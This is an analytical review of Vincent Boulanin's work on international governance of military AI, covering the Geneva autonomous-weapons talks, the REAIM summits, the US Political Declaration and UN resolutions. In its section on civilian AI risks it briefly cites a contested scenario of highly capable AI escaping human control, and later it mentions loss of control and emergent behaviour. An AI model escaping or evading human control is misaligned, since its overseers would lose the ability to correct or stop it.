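# Vincent Boulanin on governing military AI beyond autonomous weapons

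## Why Boulanin thinks autonomous weapons are too narrow a frame

Vincent Boulanin is a political scientist who directs the Governance of Artificial Intelligence Programme at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute that studies conflict, armaments and arms control. He joined SIPRI in 2014 after a doctorate in Paris, and he writes about autonomy in weapons and how armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI). According to his SIPRI staff page, *Dr Vincent Boulanin*, he has briefed the UN Security Council and spoken several times to the UN expert group on autonomous weapons. In 2024 he became an expert of the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The commission grew out of the first REAIM summit, which he attended in The Hague in 2023, so he writes about the REAIM process partly as an insider.

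The main source for Boulanin's own views is *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security*, his sole-authored review of the diplomacy of 2023 in the SIPRI Yearbook 2024. He wrote the overview of the same chapter, SIPRI's *International governance of artificial intelligence, cyberspace and outer space* (2024), with Allison Pytlak and Nivedita Raju. Much of his later work is also co-authored. *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) covers civilian technology, and *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026) covers how armed forces buy AI. The positions in co-authored texts belong to all their authors. SIPRI's publication list also includes a good deal on military AI that colleagues, among them Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun,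 wrote without him, and that work is not evidence of what he thinks.

### What the Geneva talks cover

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention. A person may supervise the weapon and be able to override it, but it can fire without their input. An AWS does not strictly need AI. Blanchard and Bruun, in SIPRI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025), point out that landmines sometimes count as AWS. They add that diplomats worry mainly about machine learning, which could let such weapons operate in open, changing surroundings and pick out individual people.

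Diplomats deal with autonomous weapons mostly in Geneva, under the 1981 Certain Conventional Weapons Convention (CCW), a framework treaty with five protocols on particular kinds of weapon. Its member states have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade, and since 2017 a group of governmental experts (GGE) has led the work. The GGE drafts language and reports to the member states, who decide what to do with it. Most of the debate is about international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict. Its rule of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and the rule of precautions requires commanders to take feasible steps to verify targets and spare civilians.

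The CCW's members decide by consensus, which in practice gives each of the 128 states a veto. For example, at their Review Conference in November 2026, around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules on AWS, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Magnus Løvold (2026), who writes for a newsletter of the advocacy group Lex International, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that at around two in the morning on the last night, the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had gone. The talks will run for two more years, and ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated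 Press report, notes that the states did not commit to binding rules.

### What they leave out

Even if the Geneva talks had succeeded, they would have left out most military AI, because AWS are used only in the attack itself. Blanchard and Bruun divide targeting into four phases: commanders set goals, staff identify targets and draw up lists, forces carry out the attack, and analysts assess the result. AI decision support systems, meaning software that filters information, makes forecasts or recommends actions to a human user, can be used in all four phases, though Blanchard and Bruun think their use for setting higher-level goals is still more aspiration than fact.

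Militaries also use AI for work other than targeting. Ukraine uses it in intelligence, and its deputy defence minister said in 2025 that AI analyses more than 50,000 video streams from the front each month, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). In command and control, the American Maven Smart System helps soldiers identify targets and helps commanders along the chain approve strikes. Logistics staff can use AI to schedule supplies and to identify from images which equipment needs maintenance. Boulanin also lists personnel management, search and rescue, and the protection of civilians. In nuclear forces, the worry is that AI in command and control could upset the stability between nuclear powers. A system can do any of these jobs without selecting and attacking a target by itself.

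Military AI can do harm even when no autonomous weapon is involved. Press reports describe two Israeli systems, the Gospel and Lavender, that analyse large intelligence datasets and help to generate strike decisions in Gaza, and Carnegie Endowment (2026) points to their "potential contribution" to the extremely high number of civilian casualties there. Software may nominate a man as a target because his daily movements resemble those of suspected fighters. If he is a civilian and an officer still approves the strike, a piloted aircraft can kill him with an ordinary bomb. Blanchard and Bruun call this an indirect risk because the error causes harm only when a human acts on it. They also warn that automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output, can turn the human into a passive approver.

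The Israeli military responds that its information systems are merely tools for analysts. The human decision in the middle does make cause and blame hard to trace, and "potential" is probably the right word for now. The same difficulty arose over the strike of 28 February 2026 on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, which killed at least 168 people by Iran's count. Chatham House noted that a month later it was still unconfirmed whether AI had played any part in planning or executing the strike.

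The boundary around AWS is also less clear than the definition suggests. In manual mode, the operator of an American Patriot missile battery decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages without the operator. Blanchard and Bruun use this example to argue that whether a weapon counts as an AWS depends on its configuration and command as much as on the machine. Rules for AWS alone would then apply to the battery in auto-fire mode but not in manual mode, even though its radar and software are the same in both.

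### The argument of the 2024 Yearbook

Boulanin argues from recent history. For a decade, he writes, the international policy community discussed AI and security "almost exclusively" in terms of autonomous weapons, because that was the technology that concerned it most. In 2023, he says, it came to see AI as a concern in its own right that could affect peace and security in many other ways, and the CCW was no longer the only forum for diplomatic talks about AI.

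This claim is too strong as a description of what experts were thinking about, and Boulanin's own publications are the best evidence against it. In June 2020 he and four co-authors published a SIPRI report on AI, strategic stability and nuclear risk, and that November he and three others published one on responsible military use of AI in general. The US Department of Defense had adopted ethical principles for military AI in February of the same year. The claim is much more accurate as a description of where states met to discuss AI and security. Individual governments and research institutes had a wider view before 2023, but states had no forum in which to act on it.

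Boulanin thinks the CCW's mandate is narrow even for AWS, because questions about strategic stability and the spread of these weapons do not fall clearly within it. In late 2023, states approved a separate discussion of AWS in the General Assembly, and he sees it as an advantage that they can raise such questions there.

Boulanin distinguishes two risk pathways in the wider field. In the first, armed forces adopt AI irresponsibly, with humanitarian and strategic consequences, and he identifies REAIM as the forum for addressing this. In the second, people can misuse advances in civilian AI in politics, in cyberspace and for violent purposes. For this he points to the AI Safety Summit, first held in the United Kingdom in November 2023.

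Both pathways came up in the Security Council on 18 July 2023, at its first formal session on AI, which the United Kingdom initiated as the Council's president. Boulanin traces the session partly to two civilian events, OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and a March 2023 open letter in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments. Generative AI therefore took up most of the session. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, spoke of disinformation and hate speech, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, warned that people could misuse the technology to develop biological weapons. Speakers also raised military AI, notably in nuclear command and control.

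Russia used the narrow frame as a procedural argument when it questioned whether the Council should discuss AI risks at all and named the CCW as the proper place for military AI. Since the CCW's talks on AI concern AWS, moving military AI there would have left most of it without a forum.

The British hosts of the AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November 2023, limited the agenda to civilian applications of "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced available. Observers took the exclusion of military uses as an effort not to compete with the CCW, the Security Council or the European Union. The hosts also kept the guest list short and aimed for a practical result, a plan under which companies test advanced models before and after release. Twenty-eight states, including the United States and China, signed the closing Bletchley Declaration.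 Boulanin considers its political commitments relatively weak, but he counts the signatures as a major win for the British government, given the distrust between London and Beijing.

Boulanin concludes that 2023 will probably be remembered as a pivotal year in the political history of AI, and he gives three reasons. First, the GGE agreed on language that could support a two-tiered approach, in which states would prohibit some AWS and place limits and requirements on all others. Its new mandate also looked like a possible endpoint for the Geneva talks, with the General Assembly as a fallback if they failed. Second, states formally accepted the need to look beyond AWS. Third, the discussion became more technical and moved to a more senior level. Delegates at REAIM discussed bias and the opacity of machine learning at length, and AI was on the agenda when Presidents Biden and Xi met that November.

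Of Boulanin's reasons, the one about autonomous weapons has held up least well. When he wrote, the GGE was due to report to a Review Conference in December 2025, but the conference did not meet until November 2026, and it extended the talks to 2028. International discussion has stayed broader than autonomous weapons, though without agreement on goals. In SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026), Blanchard and Bruun describe several parallel international efforts on military AI and observe that states have not agreed in any of them on what outcome they want. A minister's presence is evidence that a government is paying attention, but it is weak evidence of what that government would accept.

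### Civilian AI as a security problem

The Yearbook section gives the civilian pathway only a few lines. Boulanin and colleagues developed it in their 2025 report, drawing on a joint project of SIPRI and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs that consulted more than 200 experts. They found a gap between the forums, which can leave civilian products that end up on a battlefield unaddressed. Diplomats negotiating the Global Digital Compact, a General Assembly text on digital cooperation, largely left out the weaponisation of civilian AI because military matters were outside their scope. Delegates at the CCW and REAIM concentrated on AI developed in the military domain.

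The three authors sort the risks by how the harm comes about. In misuse, someone deliberately turns a technology to an end that its makers did not intend and would object to. They give a case for each of three domains:

- In politics, a fake audio clip spread in the last days of Slovakia's 2023 election campaign, in which the pro-European candidate seemed to discuss rigging the vote. He lost, though whether the clip decided the result remains disputed.
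- In cyberspace, Anthropic reported in August 2025 that criminals had used its model Claude to steal data and extort payment, and had let it choose which data to take and how much ransom to demand.
- In the physical world, armed forces have used commercial drones made by the Chinese firm DJI on a massive scale, above all in Ukraine, although the company publicly opposes any weaponisation of its products.

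Accidental risks arise without bad intent. A system may fail, or it may work as intended but have side effects. For example, chatbots could fill the internet with errors, leading people to stop believing what their government tells them in a crisis. Boulanin and his co-authors also include the possibility that highly capable AI escapes human control, a scenario they described in 2025 as highly contested. Structural risks come from the progress of AI as a whole. They include mass unemployment that feeds unrest, conflict over the minerals and water that the AI industry consumes, and the open release of powerful models, which could help weaker military powers and armed groups catch up.

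The SIPRI report acknowledges that the evidence across these categories is uneven. Misuse has already happened, and experts argue mainly about how severe it will become, while accidental and structural risks depend on longer chains of assumptions. When the authors asked a group of specialists to rate their concern from 0 to 5, misuse in politics ranked as the most pressing. More of the group saw generative AI as transformative in the digital domain than in the physical one. The authors caution that in such ratings, AI researchers tend to stress what a new model can do, whereas biosecurity experts point to the money, skill and intent that a biological weapon also requires. However, a frame that includes job losses and cobalt mining may be too broad for any disarmament forum to work with.

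The three authors propose responsible innovation, in which researchers and companies look for possible harms before release and change the design or the terms of access accordingly. They believe this could prevent or reduce most of the risks. The DJI case casts some doubt on this, since the company's declared opposition did little to keep its drones out of the war. The authors also expect the industry to need outside help. Smaller firms told them that dual-use concerns, meaning the chance that a civilian product could be used for harm, were rarely a top priority, and the authors call on governments to set minimum standards, build public capacity for testing and give such firms practical help.

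## The REAIM summits and the US Political Declaration

Boulanin sees REAIM, a series of summits, as the place to deal with armed forces that adopt AI irresponsibly. The Dutch foreign and defence ministries organised the first summit in The Hague in February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in September 2024 with Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Spain hosted the third in A Coruña in February 2026. The hosts choose whom to invite. They include companies, academics and campaigners as well as governments, but they did not invite Russia to The Hague or Seoul.

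Each summit ends with a text that the hosts prepare with other governments and then open for endorsement. Unlike at the CCW, no state has a veto, so a government that dislikes the text can decline to endorse it and the others can go ahead. The tradeoff is that endorsement creates no legal duty, and none of the three texts assigns anyone to check what endorsers do afterwards. In REAIM (2023)'s 25-point Call to Action, for example, the endorsers invite states to develop national strategies and principles for military AI, although the United States and the United Kingdom already had them.

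### Boulanin's verdict on The Hague

Boulanin traces the first summit to 2021, when the Dutch parliament told the government to take a leading role in setting global norms for responsible military AI. DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023) instead describes parliament's motion as a call to work on a treaty regulating autonomous weapons. If that is right, parliament wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons, and the result was a broader discussion of military AI. Boulanin says the organisers wanted to complement the expert talks in Geneva, not repeat them.

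Boulanin judges that the summit largely met its organisers' three aims of moving the topic up the political agenda, mobilising a wide group of people for concrete next steps, and spreading knowledge. Representatives of 80 governments attended, some of them ministers, and 57 of those states endorsed the Call. He counts 2,500 participants, compared with around 200, mostly officials, at a usual GGE meeting. The Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023) puts the summit's attendance at about 2,000. The programme combined plenaries with breakout sessions, an online talk show, an academic forum, a wargame and product demonstrations, a format he thinks helped people share information and look for solutions.

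These aims are fairly easy to meet, since a summit attended by ministers puts a topic on the agenda more or less by being held. Boulanin offers no evidence that the summit changed any armed force's practice, though he could hardly have had any within a year. He writes that only time will tell whether REAIM develops a role in international governance.

Boulanin wrongly describes the creation of a global commission on military AI as the key element of the Call, which does not mention a commission. The Dutch government announced the commission alongside the text, so the 57 states did not endorse it by endorsing the Call.

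### Three criticisms, and what the later summits changed

Boulanin also reports three criticisms, based on his observations as a participant. He attributes them to other people and does not say how far he shares them.

Some participants, mainly from civil society, thought the event focused too much on the military benefits of AI. They objected to arms manufacturers displaying products there, and to a Call that was highly positive about military AI and avoided autonomous weapons. The text of the Call only partly supports their criticism. It does not mention autonomous weapons, but its endorsers list unreliable systems, unclear liability and unintended escalation among their concerns. They warn both that premature adoption could cause inadvertent harm and that slow adopters may end up at a military disadvantage.

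The Seoul summit addressed much of this. Its 20-point Blueprint for Action (REAIM, 2024) lists AI-enabled weapons first among the applications that could deserve particular attention, ahead of decision support, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. It names an arms race and a lower threshold for conflict as risks, and calls for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The endorsers also reassured their own developers that work on responsible AI need not hamper research and innovation.

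Some of these gains were lost in A Coruña. The 28-point Pathways to Action (REAIM, 2026) has no list of high-impact applications and no nuclear clause, and it mentions autonomous weapons only in reference to the GGE's work. It is firmer on decision support systems, which the endorsers say should support human judgement, not replace it.

Government delegates complained about the process. A limited group of mainly Western states had drafted the Call, and it circulated so late that some governments could not study it properly. The hosts then listed states as endorsers unless they opted out, so the count of 57 is weaker evidence of support than it appears. India, Brazil and South Africa decided not to endorse the Call.

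In the first half of 2024, ahead of South Korea's REAIM summit, the organisers held regional consultations in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi and Santiago, and online for Europe and North America. *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), a commentary from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, argues that inclusiveness was perhaps their most important feature, because smaller and poorer countries got a chance to work out their own positions. Boulanin's SIPRI colleagues Palayer and Bruun report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) that 63 countries from every continent adopted the Blueprint. China, India and Israel attended the summit but did not adopt it.

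The organisers held five more consultations in 2025, but support still fell. When the summit closed, 35 of the 85 states present had endorsed the Pathways. By 26 February the number was 40, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), and a later list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 names. At least 28 of those are European and four are African. India, Brazil and South Africa are still not on the list. The United States had endorsed both earlier texts and China had endorsed only the Call, but neither endorsed the Pathways.

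Delegates told Reuters, in a report Dawn published as *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign anything jointly, a problem that better drafting could have done little to solve. RSIS adds that the summit had been delayed from the second half of 2025 and lost momentum in the meantime. The one gain was that Austria and Ireland, the only EU members that had not endorsed the Call, are both on the Spanish list.

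Boulanin's last criticism concerned the substance of the Call, which several observers found did not go beyond the 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons that CCW states adopted in 2019. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a pre-emptive ban, saw the Call as a missed opportunity to begin serious discussion of new rules and limits.

The texts have steadily improved on this point. In Seoul the endorsers agreed that personnel should be able to understand, explain and trace what an AI system produces, though RSIS complained that they offered no guidance on implementation and no resources. The Pathways are much more specific. States are to test systems against defined uses, keep audit trails, report incidents and conduct legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons. They are also to consider assessing risks before deployment, and to encourage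 the appointment of a national focal point, such as a Chief Responsible AI Officer. An outsider could in principle check whether a defence ministry had done these things, which was not true of most measures in the Call. However, the Pathways still use soft verbs, and the measures between states are voluntary.

The Global Commission was supposed to supply some of the substance. When Boulanin wrote, the Dutch government had not yet announced the commission's members or programme. The commission convened immediately after the Seoul summit and published its report, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025. RSIS compared the report with the Pathways and found that states had taken up its guiding principles but only two of its five core recommendations: to anchor military AI in law and ethics, and to adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life. States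 left out a legally binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a permanent mechanism for dialogue and a central network of experts.

The commission's secretariat, the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, is more positive. HCSS (2026) presents the report's mention in the Pathways as a direct contribution to policy, but in that text the endorsers only "take note" of it. RSIS's assessment is more convincing, because states accepted the advice that restated what they had already said and passed over the parts that would have bound them or required new institutions. Boulanin is closely connected to this outcome as one of the commission's experts.

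### The Political Declaration

The United States presented its own text, the Political Declaration, on the last day of the Hague summit. Javadi and Onderco (2024), in *What does global military AI governance need?*, write that this surprised the organisers, and they suspect that the Call does not mention the Declaration partly to keep China among the endorsers. Boulanin writes that the United States had worked on the text with a few other countries, but *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that no other nation publicly signed the first version.

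The Declaration is for states only, and its scope is as wide as REAIM's. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) explains that "military AI capabilities" include payroll, recruitment and promotion software as well as weapons and decision support. Steene helped to develop the Declaration at the US Department of Defense. *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (Inside Unmanned Systems) sets out the twelve measures in the February 2023 version. The revised version of November 2023 has ten.

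| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Adopt, publish and implement principles for military AI | Ensure that military organisations adopt and implement the Declaration's principles |
| Law | Effective steps, such as legal reviews | Appropriate steps, such as legal reviews; consider using AI to protect civilians |
| Nuclear weapons | Human control and involvement in all critical actions | No measure |
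| Senior officials | Oversight of all high-consequence applications | Effective and appropriate oversight of high-consequence applications |
| Personnel | Appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgement | Appropriate care |
| Bias | Deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias | Proactive steps to minimise it |
| Development | Auditable methods, data, design and documentation | The same, transparent to and auditable by the state's own defence personnel |
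| Training | Enough understanding of a system to make judgements in context | The same, and also to reduce automation bias |
| Uses | Explicit and well defined | No change |
| Testing | Rigorous, across the life cycle; monitoring of self-learning systems | The same, with monitoring as one possible method |
| Failures | Ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to switch systems off | Appropriate safeguards, with these abilities as examples |
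| Further talks | Continued discussion, including about exports | In a separate list of commitments, without exports |

Javadi and Onderco write that the American position did not change between February and the time they wrote, but several changes to the declaration's text gave governments more discretion. Safeguards against failure that had been required became examples, and the text no longer covers exports. The removal of "human judgement" matters less than it seems, because the training measure still calls for users to make informed judgements. Steene and Jenks note that the audit measure gives no one outside a country's defence establishment the right to inspect anything. The additions on automation bias and the protection of civilians are useful.

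The biggest change was the removal of the nuclear measure. The United States, the United Kingdom and France had already made the same commitment jointly in 2022, so the measure was hardly a problem for them. According to Palayer and Bruun, the states in the intended audience that balked included some without nuclear weapons, which thought a rule on how to control such weapons would legitimise them.

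 Palayer and Bruun do not name these states, and that they had no nuclear weapons is an inference from the objection itself.

The revision succeeded in attracting endorsements. Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32 endorsing states on 1 November 2023, and the count rose to 47 later that month (Vergun, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, 2023), 51 in January 2024 (Javadi and Onderco), 54 by the first plenary meeting in March (Akin Gump, *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI*, 2024) and 58 at the end of the year (Palayer and Bruun). At the plenary, the endorsers planned three working groups, one on testing and safeguards, one on training and documentation, and one on legal reviews, senior oversight and bias. Just Security reports that the process stopped after the US administration changed in 2025.

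In his brief published comment on the Declaration, Boulanin mentions its launch and asks whether South Korea would use it as the basis for a more substantial outcome in Seoul. South Korea did so only to a small extent. The Blueprint's endorsers acknowledge the Declaration as one initiative among several and do not build on its list of measures. Yet their nuclear clause repeats the wording of the measure that Washington had dropped and adds a reference to the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons, which directly addresses the worry about legitimising them. The drafters may instead have taken the wording from the 2022 commitment. The clause was gone again by A Coruña.

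### Boulanin's own part in the summits

Boulanin had a role at all three summits. In The Hague he chaired a session on the responsible adoption of AI in the nuclear domain, which SIPRI held with the Swiss foreign ministry. According to SIPRI (2023), the session was meant to find measures that would help AI limit nuclear risk instead of increasing it. In Seoul he moderated a panel, again with the Swiss government, on lessons from the autonomous weapons debate for the debate about military decision-making, and SIPRI (2024) reports that the room was full. A chair's job is to draw out other people's views, so neither session is good evidence of his own.

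In A Coruña he spoke as a panellist about agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. SIPRI reports that he explored whether such systems pose fundamentally new challenges for international peace and security, and set out which concerns policymakers should prioritise now, particularly within REAIM. Its notice does not include his answers.

Both the Declaration and the Pathways rely on testing a system for defined uses, and an AI agent that can take on many kinds of task is hard to test that way. The Pathways do not mention agents, but they do refer to loss of control and emergent behaviour. They also warn that capabilities may advance faster than methods of assurance, even as far as artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, but propose no separate measures for that case.

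### Do non-binding texts constrain anyone?

Campaigners for a treaty think texts like these are harmful. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the American Journal of International Law, quotes an official of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots who called the Declaration an attempt to "radically undermine" the effort towards a treaty.

 The worry is that a government can look responsible at no cost while pressure for binding rules drains away.

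The drafting history gives this some support. Steene and Jenks trace the measure on bias to an existing Pentagon principle, and they illustrate senior oversight with reviews that a Pentagon directive already required. For the United States, then, much of the Declaration was a promise to continue existing policies. Endorsing it could still mean new commitments for a state that had no such policies.

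In Boulanin's account of the 2023 GGE, the chair proposed that autonomous weapons should be sufficiently reliable, understandable, explainable and traceable. Boulanin observes that the states that pushed back most had adopted such principles at home, notably the United States and the United Kingdom. They argued that the principles had no basis in IHL. This makes it harder to expect voluntary principles to become law, since two of their earliest adopters resisted that step.

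Defenders of REAIM reply that a treaty may not come soon, if at all, and that middle powers can build norms in the meantime. RSIS points out that the Netherlands and South Korea started the process and can sustain it without the great powers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* goes further, arguing that middle powers should take over some of the Declaration's capacity-building work and stop worrying about how much Washington and Beijing take part.

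In *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) on the 2025 consultations, Afina found that states had developed or implemented national strategies since 2024 and could name good practices in areas such as legal review. She credits sustained regional dialogue for this progress, but UNIDIR facilitated that dialogue, and governments buying more AI might have written the strategies anyway.

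The reply is convincing for only some risks. Middle powers can hold their own forces to the Pathways and help poorer states carry out legal reviews without agreement from Washington or Beijing. But preventing an arms race or an accidental escalation between nuclear powers requires restraint from the states that stayed away. In A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the difficulty as a prisoner's dilemma, according to The Free Press Journal's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*. He said governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while adversaries move fast.

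Boulanin has not taken a clear side in this dispute. He comes closest in remarking that even the Bletchley Declaration's commitments were positive at a time of increasing competition. REAIM has proved more durable than the American initiative, since it continued after losing its most powerful supporter. But the A Coruña summit ended with no sign of a fourth, and many states said in Afina's consultations that they would rather deliberate at the United Nations, where the Netherlands and South Korea had already taken the same agenda.

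## The UN General Assembly resolutions

The Netherlands and South Korea took the REAIM agenda to the UN General Assembly in 2024, a year after Austria had raised autonomous weapons there. States now vote on two separate resolutions every autumn. Austria's series covers lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), the UN's usual term for AWS, and the Dutch and South Korean series covers AI in the military domain as a whole. People often confuse the two series, partly because each has led to a report by the secretary-general and then to an informal meeting.

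Each text also goes through two votes. The First Committee, the Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security, approves a draft in October or November, and the full Assembly adopts it weeks later. The table gives the votes in the full Assembly.

| Resolution | Subject | Adopted | For–against–abstaining | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 | LAWS | 22 December 2023 | 152 for | Secretary-general's report on LAWS |
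| 79/62 | LAWS | 2 December 2024 | 166–3–15 | Two days of consultations in New York |
| 79/239 | Military AI | 24 December 2024 | 159–2–5 | Secretary-general's report on military AI |
| 80/57 | LAWS | 1 December 2025 | 164–6–7 | No new meeting; a call on CCW states to finish their work |
| 80/58 | Military AI | 1 December 2025 | 167–5–5 | Three days of exchanges in Geneva |

In the First Committee, the LAWS drafts received 164 yes votes in 2023, according to Boulanin, 161 in 2024, according to Klare in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, and 156 in 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots. Small differences between the committee vote and the full Assembly vote are weak evidence that states changed their minds. A short online post, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, attributes the 2024 increase from 161 to 166 to five states, including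 Botswana and Grenada, that recorded a yes vote only in the full Assembly.

The 159 votes on resolution 79/239 were almost certainly cast in the full Assembly, not in the First Committee as Palayer and Bruun state. They date the votes to 24 December, when the full Assembly adopted the text, but the committee had dealt with the draft on 6 November.

### What the resolutions ask for

In the 2023 LAWS resolution, states expressed concern about an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of autonomous weapons to armed groups. They put the subject on the Assembly's agenda and asked Secretary-General Guterres to collect governments' views. A year later they asked for consultations in New York, open to governments, civil society and industry. In 2025 they only encouraged "further exchanges" and called on CCW members to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future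 negotiations".

The UN General Assembly's first resolution on military AI, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), covers systems from before their design to their decommissioning and excludes civilian AI. States affirmed that international law applies at every stage and agreed to help developing countries on a voluntary basis. They also asked Guterres for a report focused on "areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems", which kept the two series of resolutions from overlapping. Palayer and Bruun note that the drafters kept the spirit of the Seoul summit's Blueprint but left out its reference to weapons of mass destruction.

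None of these resolutions binds states, so a government that votes in favour accepts no legal duty to change any weapon, software or procedure. A majority can, however, commission reports, convene meetings and open treaty negotiations.

### Boulanin's case for a second track

In his account of Austria's 2023 resolution, Boulanin argued for involving the Assembly. Several states had warned for years that they would take autonomous weapons to another forum if the GGE kept underdelivering. They saw a danger that Boulanin calls a single point of failure, an engineering term for a part whose breakdown stops the entire system. While states discussed AWS only in the CCW, a deadlock there could end the whole effort to regulate them. He thinks discussing AWS at the Assembly adds some redundancy.

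The Assembly can take up questions of stability and proliferation. It also need not work by consensus, so Boulanin thinks it may reach more substantial outcomes. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Action Treaty* (2024) likewise complains that a handful of major military powers have repeatedly used the CCW's consensus rule to block proposals for treaty negotiations.

On 1 November 2023, the First Committee approved Austria's draft with 164 of the 169 votes cast, or about 97 per cent. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against it. Eight states, including China, Israel and Türkiye, abstained, and abstentions do not count as votes cast. The voting rule mattered because the CCW decides by consensus, so either Russia or India alone could have blocked the same text there.

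The five votes against the draft were far too few to defeat it. Boulanin describes the Assembly's rule as a two-thirds majority, under which defeat would have required 57 of those 169 votes to be against. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) refers to a simple majority, under which it would have required 85.

The 97 per cent is a poor guide to support for a treaty because the draft only asked for a report and a place on the agenda. The United States, the United Kingdom and France also made their support conditional on the text naming the GGE as the main forum. Boulanin suggests that their approval can be read as an admission that too much is at stake to rely on the CCW alone. Their approval may equally have been an easy way to keep the real negotiations in a forum where each of them has a veto. The second reading seems more likely for the United States and the United Kingdom,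 given their resistance to new requirements in the GGE that year.

Boulanin himself expects the Assembly's discussions to run into the same conceptual and political disputes as the CCW's. In the 2023 GGE, states disagreed about:

- whether to aim for binding rules or voluntary measures;
- whether they needed a definition of AWS before negotiating;
- whether ethics should count alongside IHL;
- whether human control should be the pivotal concept;
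- whether to leave legal reviews and risk reduction to each government.

The main military powers' reluctance to accept new rules is a bigger problem for Boulanin's argument than he allows, because it also limits the General Assembly's usefulness as a backup. Voting there gets around the veto, and a majority could open treaty talks over those powers' objections, but the resulting treaty would bind only the states that joined it.

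In the SIPRI Yearbook 2026, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin also mention the possibility of negotiating outside the UN, as states did for the 1997 convention on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 convention on cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China have not joined either convention.

### 2025: New York waits for Geneva

The consultations that states had requested took place in New York on 12–13 May 2025, with 96 states attending. They were the first mandated meeting on AWS at UN headquarters. Delegates discussed human rights outside armed conflict, for example when police use such weapons, and the risk that armed groups will acquire them, which supports Boulanin's point about scope. Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross both called for a binding instrument. Most states still considered the CCW the most suitable forum for now and wanted the New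 York talks to complement it.

Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin conclude from the year's events that states were waiting for the GGE to finish in 2026 before deciding on anything further. They observe that the GGE's three-year mandate focused discussion in Geneva but made states cautious elsewhere. This is a problem for the idea of redundancy, because states were waiting for the outcome in the CCW before acting in the forum meant to serve as its backup.

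Guterres published his report on military AI in June 2025. He had received 49 submissions, 31 of them from member states, whereas 73 states had contributed to the LAWS report a year earlier. The three authors take this as a sign that governments have more capacity to deal with autonomous weapons, or at least more developed positions on them. The gap is somewhat smaller than it appears, because the 73 states sent only 58 submissions, some of them joint, but it is consistent with the much longer history of the AWS debate.

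In their submissions, states saw benefits in speed, precision and the protection of civilians. They worried about shorter decision times in targeting, loss of human control, and miscalculation that leads to escalation. Many contributors thought these risks were greatest where AI supports decisions to use force. Guterres urged nuclear-armed states to agree that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. He also asked for a "dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI and encouraged regional confidence-building measures.

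States took a step towards such a process in December, when they agreed to hold exchanges in Geneva. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin suggest that states chose Geneva over New York to draw on the expertise built up there during the AWS debate. Sixty-six co-sponsors joined the Netherlands and South Korea on the resolution, up from 21 in 2024.

The United States voted for the LAWS resolution in 2024 and Israel abstained, but both voted against it in 2025. That year they also opposed the military AI resolution, which only Russia and North Korea had voted against in 2024. The three authors attribute the shift on LAWS to factors including the change of administration in Washington, geopolitical tension and objections to the text itself. According to Just Security, the United States objected to the military AI resolution on the more basic grounds that deciding the future of AI at the UN would be a gross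 violation of national sovereignty. Better drafting is therefore unlikely to satisfy the United States.

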